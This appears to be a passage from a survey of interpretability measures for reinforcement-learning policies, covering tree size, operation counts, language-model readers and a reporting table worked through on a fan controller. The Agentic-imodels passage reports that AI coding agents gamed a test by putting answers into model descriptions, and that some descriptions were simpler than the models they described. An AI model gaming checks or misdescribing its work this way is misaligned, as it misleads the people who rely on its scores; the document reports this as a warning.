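In their 2025 paper on distilling policies into programs, Kohler and colleagues wanted measures that also work for policies without leaves. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Take a neural network that someone has already trained to play the task well.
2. Distil it into smaller policies of four kinds: linear policies, ordinary trees, trees with oblique splits, and small neural networks.
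3. Rewrite each small policy as plain Python, run it for 100 episodes on the same processors, and record the time per action and the size of the program in bytes.

They call the rewriting "unfolding". A policy can be a single call to a software library, which hides the calculation. Unfolding writes out every operation in the order the program runs them. For example, the unfolded linear policy for MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, calculates a weighted sum of position and velocity for each of three actions, then compares the sums one by one to find the largest. Without unfolding, policies of the same kind got almost the same scores even when one had many times more parameters than another.

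The distillation produced roughly 40,000 policies, about 35,000 of them for simple control tasks such as balancing a pole. Trees took less time per action than neural networks, but a network could take fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. For example, a pole-balancing network with two hidden layers of two units each uses all 22 of its weights and constants for every action, while a balanced tree with 22 thresholds uses at most five. In the program text, however, each threshold needs its own "if" and "else", while the network's weights are written together in a few sums.

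No kind of policy was best on every task. A neural network gave the best combination of return and simplicity on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. The task also had a large effect. When Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict the time per action from properties of the task, the number of state features accounted for 81% of the importance. This is another reason not to compare policies for different tasks by their size or speed.

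Time per action meets their objection to node counts, that one decision uses only part of the tree. For ordinary trees, though, the expected path length does so too, and it doesn't vary with the processor. Size in bytes is even less useful for comparing two trees. Suppose someone writes the fan controller's chain and balanced tree as programs, using lines like "if t <= 20:" and "a = 0", with four spaces for each level of indentation:

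| Program | Size in bytes |
| --- | --- |
| Chain, written with "elif" | 182 |
| Balanced tree | 350 |
| Chain, with each test nested under the last "else" | 482 |

The Python code for the chain is either much smaller or much larger than the code for the balanced tree, depending on whether the chain's tests are nested, which Python's usual style guide leaves open. Without indentation, the balanced tree and the nested chain both take 174 bytes, because both have seven tests and eight leaves.

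Kohler and colleagues checked their measures against earlier user studies rather than having people read the policies. Those studies had found that people understand trees more easily than equations and that a tree's size matters. A measure can agree with both findings and still rank two particular trees wrongly. Kohler and colleagues leave open whether to add up the time over a whole episode, which could make sense because an operator may have to consult the policy at every step. The sum gave the same trade-offs in their experiments, but it is awkward for tasks where a good policy finishes early.

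Their appendix also shows how easily node counts and leaf counts can cause confusion. It lists trees with 4 to 128 nodes and a leaf limit of twice the number of nodes, but a binary tree has fewer leaves than nodes, so a reader can't tell which leaf counts the results cover.

### Counting operations

A related measure, the number of operations a program carries out to get one answer, has better human evidence. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on made-up data with two to five features. For each model, they worked out the output for one input, then the output after a small change to that input.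 Guessing would have been right half the time on either question.

| Model | Right on the first input | Right after the change | Right on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People took longer to answer both questions as the number of operations rose, although on the second question this was clearest for decision trees. With more operations, they were clearly less accurate on trees, but their accuracy showed no clear trend on the other two kinds of model.

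For a tree, this measure depends only on path length. At each test, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and makes a comparison, and it needs two more operations at the end. A path with d tests therefore takes 3d + 2 operations, which matches the paper's examples of 17 operations for five tests and 32 for ten. The result is still valuable because it shows that people made more mistakes on longer paths, whereas the survey of animal trees found no significant effect of that kind. The number of features may explain some of the extra mistakes, since the data with more features also led to more operations. The experiment provides no evidence about leaf count, because people only had to follow single paths.

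There is only weak evidence that operation counts make different kinds of model comparable, which was their purpose. Slack and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the operation count from the effect of the model type, because their logistic regressions and neural networks had counts that didn't overlap. A total also counts looking up a number the same as multiplying two decimals. For an oblique tree, reporting comparisons and multiplications separately is more informative.

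Slack and colleagues also describe two sets of experiments by Lage and colleagues that give reasons not to rely on any one proxy. In six studies with 900 people in total, more complex sets of rules took longer to use but didn't significantly reduce accuracy. In the other set, people's responses helped an algorithm choose between trees. The chosen trees did well on different proxies, such as the number of nodes or the mean path length, depending on the dataset.

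### Counting conditions

*BASIL* (2025) evolves policies made of rules and penalizes the total number of conditions in them. If each leaf of a tree is treated as one rule, this total is 35 for the fan's chain and 24 for the balanced tree, the same as Piltaver and colleagues' first metric with equal weights. But if repeated temperature tests are merged into ranges, such as "above 30 and at most 32", both trees have 14 conditions. A paper that reports this total should state whether it merges repeated tests.

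"Explanation size" also has more than one definition. Souza and colleagues count the distinct features on a path, so the leaf for speed 6 in the chain has an explanation size of 1. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) uses the same term, but its definition applied to a tree would count the whole path from the root, giving the same leaf an explanation size of 7.

Which parts of a policy are counted can matter more than how they are counted. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) compares two policies for the submarine game Seaquest. The older one, NUDGE, has 16 rules with 46 conditions and checks 23.56 conditions per decision on average. The new one, NEXUS, has two to four rules with three or four conditions and checks at most 3 per decision, which the paper describes as well within the limits of human working memory. But NUDGE's rules choose actions, while NEXUS's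 rules choose a skill and a neural network then picks the actions. The count leaves out the networks, as the paper acknowledges. Someone who reads NEXUS's rules can predict which skill the agent will use, but not which way the submarine will move.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) measures how often each rule contributes to a decision, and suggests using this to choose which rules to show people. For a tree, the equivalent is the share of decisions made at each leaf. Showing the most-used leaves first is a good way to introduce someone to the agent's normal behaviour, but it works poorly for a safety review because the rules for emergencies would come last.

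### Language models as readers

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a test of whether a policy can be explained in words. One language model reads the policy's program and writes an explanation without going through it line by line. A second model checks the explanation for programming jargon. A third sees the explanation but not the program, and tries to write the program again, five times. The score is how closely the best of the five attempts behaves like the original. (Kohler and colleagues describe the method as using a language model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text, but it compares behaviour.)

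To see whether the score falls when a program becomes harder to understand, they added useless code to 20 policies for a strategy game:

| Program to explain | Same action as the original | Same match result as the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| With 10 useless lines | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| With 23 useless lines | 73.2% | 49.0% |
| *For comparison: a different policy, picked at random* | 73.3% | 61.5% |

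With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt programs were no closer to the originals than a random policy from the same set. But counting lines would have ranked the three versions in the same order. For trees, the cleaning steps would remove this kind of useless code anyway.

The other experiment shows that the score doesn't just measure length. Ten plainly written programs all scored 1, and ten deliberately obscure programs for the same problems all scored 0, even though one obscure program has four lines and its plain counterpart has thirteen. The problems were standard, such as calculating factorials, so a language model may have needed little more than the name of the task to write the plain versions.

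Bashir and colleagues tested no human readers and say that user studies should remain the gold standard. They also point out that a language model may have more information about a game than the people who want to learn it from the policy. The test would probably be useless for comparing the two fan controllers. Both should score close to 1, because "off up to 20 degrees, then one setting higher for every two degrees" explains both.

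They warned against using the score as a training objective. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did this with a different test, and its results support the warning. The test had 200 questions about models that predict a number, such as what a model predicts for a given input or which input would produce a given output. A language model had to answer from the model's printed description alone. AI coding agents then designed new models to do well on 43 of the questions. Some of the new models scored much worse on the other 157, and their descriptions often contained the answers to the first 43.

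Most of the new models generalized to new questions, and scores from different language models agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85. But some descriptions were simpler than the models they described. One design prints a straight-line effect for a feature but predicts with a more complicated curve. The same could happen with a policy, so the tree that people or language models read has to be the tree that controls the agent. Singh and colleagues also say it is unclear how well their scores measure what people understand.

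Another problem is that a language model may not need the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, including their mistakes. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. Given only a task description and the class names, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Explanations usually added little. The language models were fairly small and didn't reason before answering, so larger ones might make more use of an explanation.

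A language model could similarly guess, without reading the tree, that a cart should move towards the side its pole is leaning. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the cases where the classifier makes mistakes. For a policy, this would mean asking about states where it does something unusual. As with human readers, it would also help to ask the questions without the tree, and again with two of the tree's actions swapped. If the answers stay the same, the test isn't measuring how readable the tree is.

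### A reporting table

Eight entries cover most of what a reader needs. To fill them in for the two fan controllers, suppose each runs for 100 episodes of 70 decisions, with the room at or below 20 degrees 90% of the time and the other seven settings equally common. The reward is 1 for each decision made while the room is at or below 26 degrees, so the mean return is 66 out of a possible 70. The spread of returns is invented.

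| Entry | Balanced tree | Chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaf count after collapsing | 8 (8 as written, all visited) | 8 (8 as written, all visited) |
| Depth | 3 | 7 |
| Expected path length | 3 | 1.39 |
| Explanation size (distinct features per path) | 1 | 1 |
| Split type | Single-feature tests, with a fixed action in each leaf | The same |
| Meaning of features | Room temperature in °C, which anyone can read off a thermometer | The same |
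| Return (mean ± standard deviation over episodes) | 66 ± 3 | 66 ± 3 |
| Test with human readers | None | None |

A paper that reported only leaf count and return would make these two trees look identical. Depth favours the balanced tree and expected path length favours the chain, so reporting only one of those two measures would also mislead.

The entry should include the spread of the return, because it can change how a result looks. Ringer and Tokic set 1,500 as the return at which a simulated two-legged robot counts as walking steadily. Their distilled tree averages 1,815, with a spread of 1,061. If that is the standard deviation across episodes and the returns follow a bell curve, the robot falls short of 1,500 in about 38% of episodes, even though its average is above that threshold. For trained trees, the entry should also give the number of training runs and the spread between them.

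The last entry can be "None", which is more useful than a general claim that trees are interpretable. The table can include a language model's score if the entry names the model and also gives its score without the tree, but the result shouldn't be listed as a test with human readers.

### Which entry to look at

Someone who has to audit the whole policy should start with the leaf count, which is the number of rules to read. The split type and the meaning of the features then show how much work each rule takes. The two fan trees match on all these entries, but the chain may be easier to audit because its thresholds run in order from 20 to 32, while those of the balanced tree appear on the page as 26, 22, 20, 24, 30, 28 and 32. Most people would probably rather read the chain to check that the fan never slows down as the room gets warmer. The table has no entry for this difference, which could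 be tested in an experiment with readers.

For explaining one action, the path length and the explanation size matter most. At 31 degrees, finding the action takes seven tests in the chain and three in the balanced tree, but the explanation for both is that the temperature is between 30 and 32. The expected path length is a good summary only if people ask about all decisions equally often. If they ask only when the fan is noisy, at speeds 5 to 7, the chain takes 6.7 tests on average and the balanced tree still takes 3. The average should then weight each decision by how often people ask about it, as Piltaver and colleagues' metrics allow. Some people will want to know what would have led to a different action, and Izza and colleagues show that the conditions on a single path are enough to answer that too.

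Finding a fault is the hardest task to judge from the table. Suppose a typing error makes the fan switch off above 32 degrees. The leaf count, depth and explanation size stay the same in both trees. The return could fall, but not if all the test episodes take place in winter. A reader who knows that the feature is room temperature and the actions are fan speeds will notice "off" straight after "speed 6". The same error is easy to miss if the feature is called x₀ and the actions are numbered 0 to 7. So the first entry to check is the meaning of the features, followed by the return in episodes that start in rare states.

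If a reviewer can describe a fault in advance, a computer can search for it. Kohler and colleagues give the example of asking whether a spacecraft close to the ground could ever push itself downwards. A solver either finds a state where the policy does this or proves that there isn't one. They ran 500 random queries of this kind per task, on neural networks only, and they say that designing queries to cover every risk is an open problem. For the fan, one query about temperatures above 32 degrees would reveal the error, but someone has to think to ask it. Only an experiment with planted faults can measure how often readers find faults that nobody thought to ask about.
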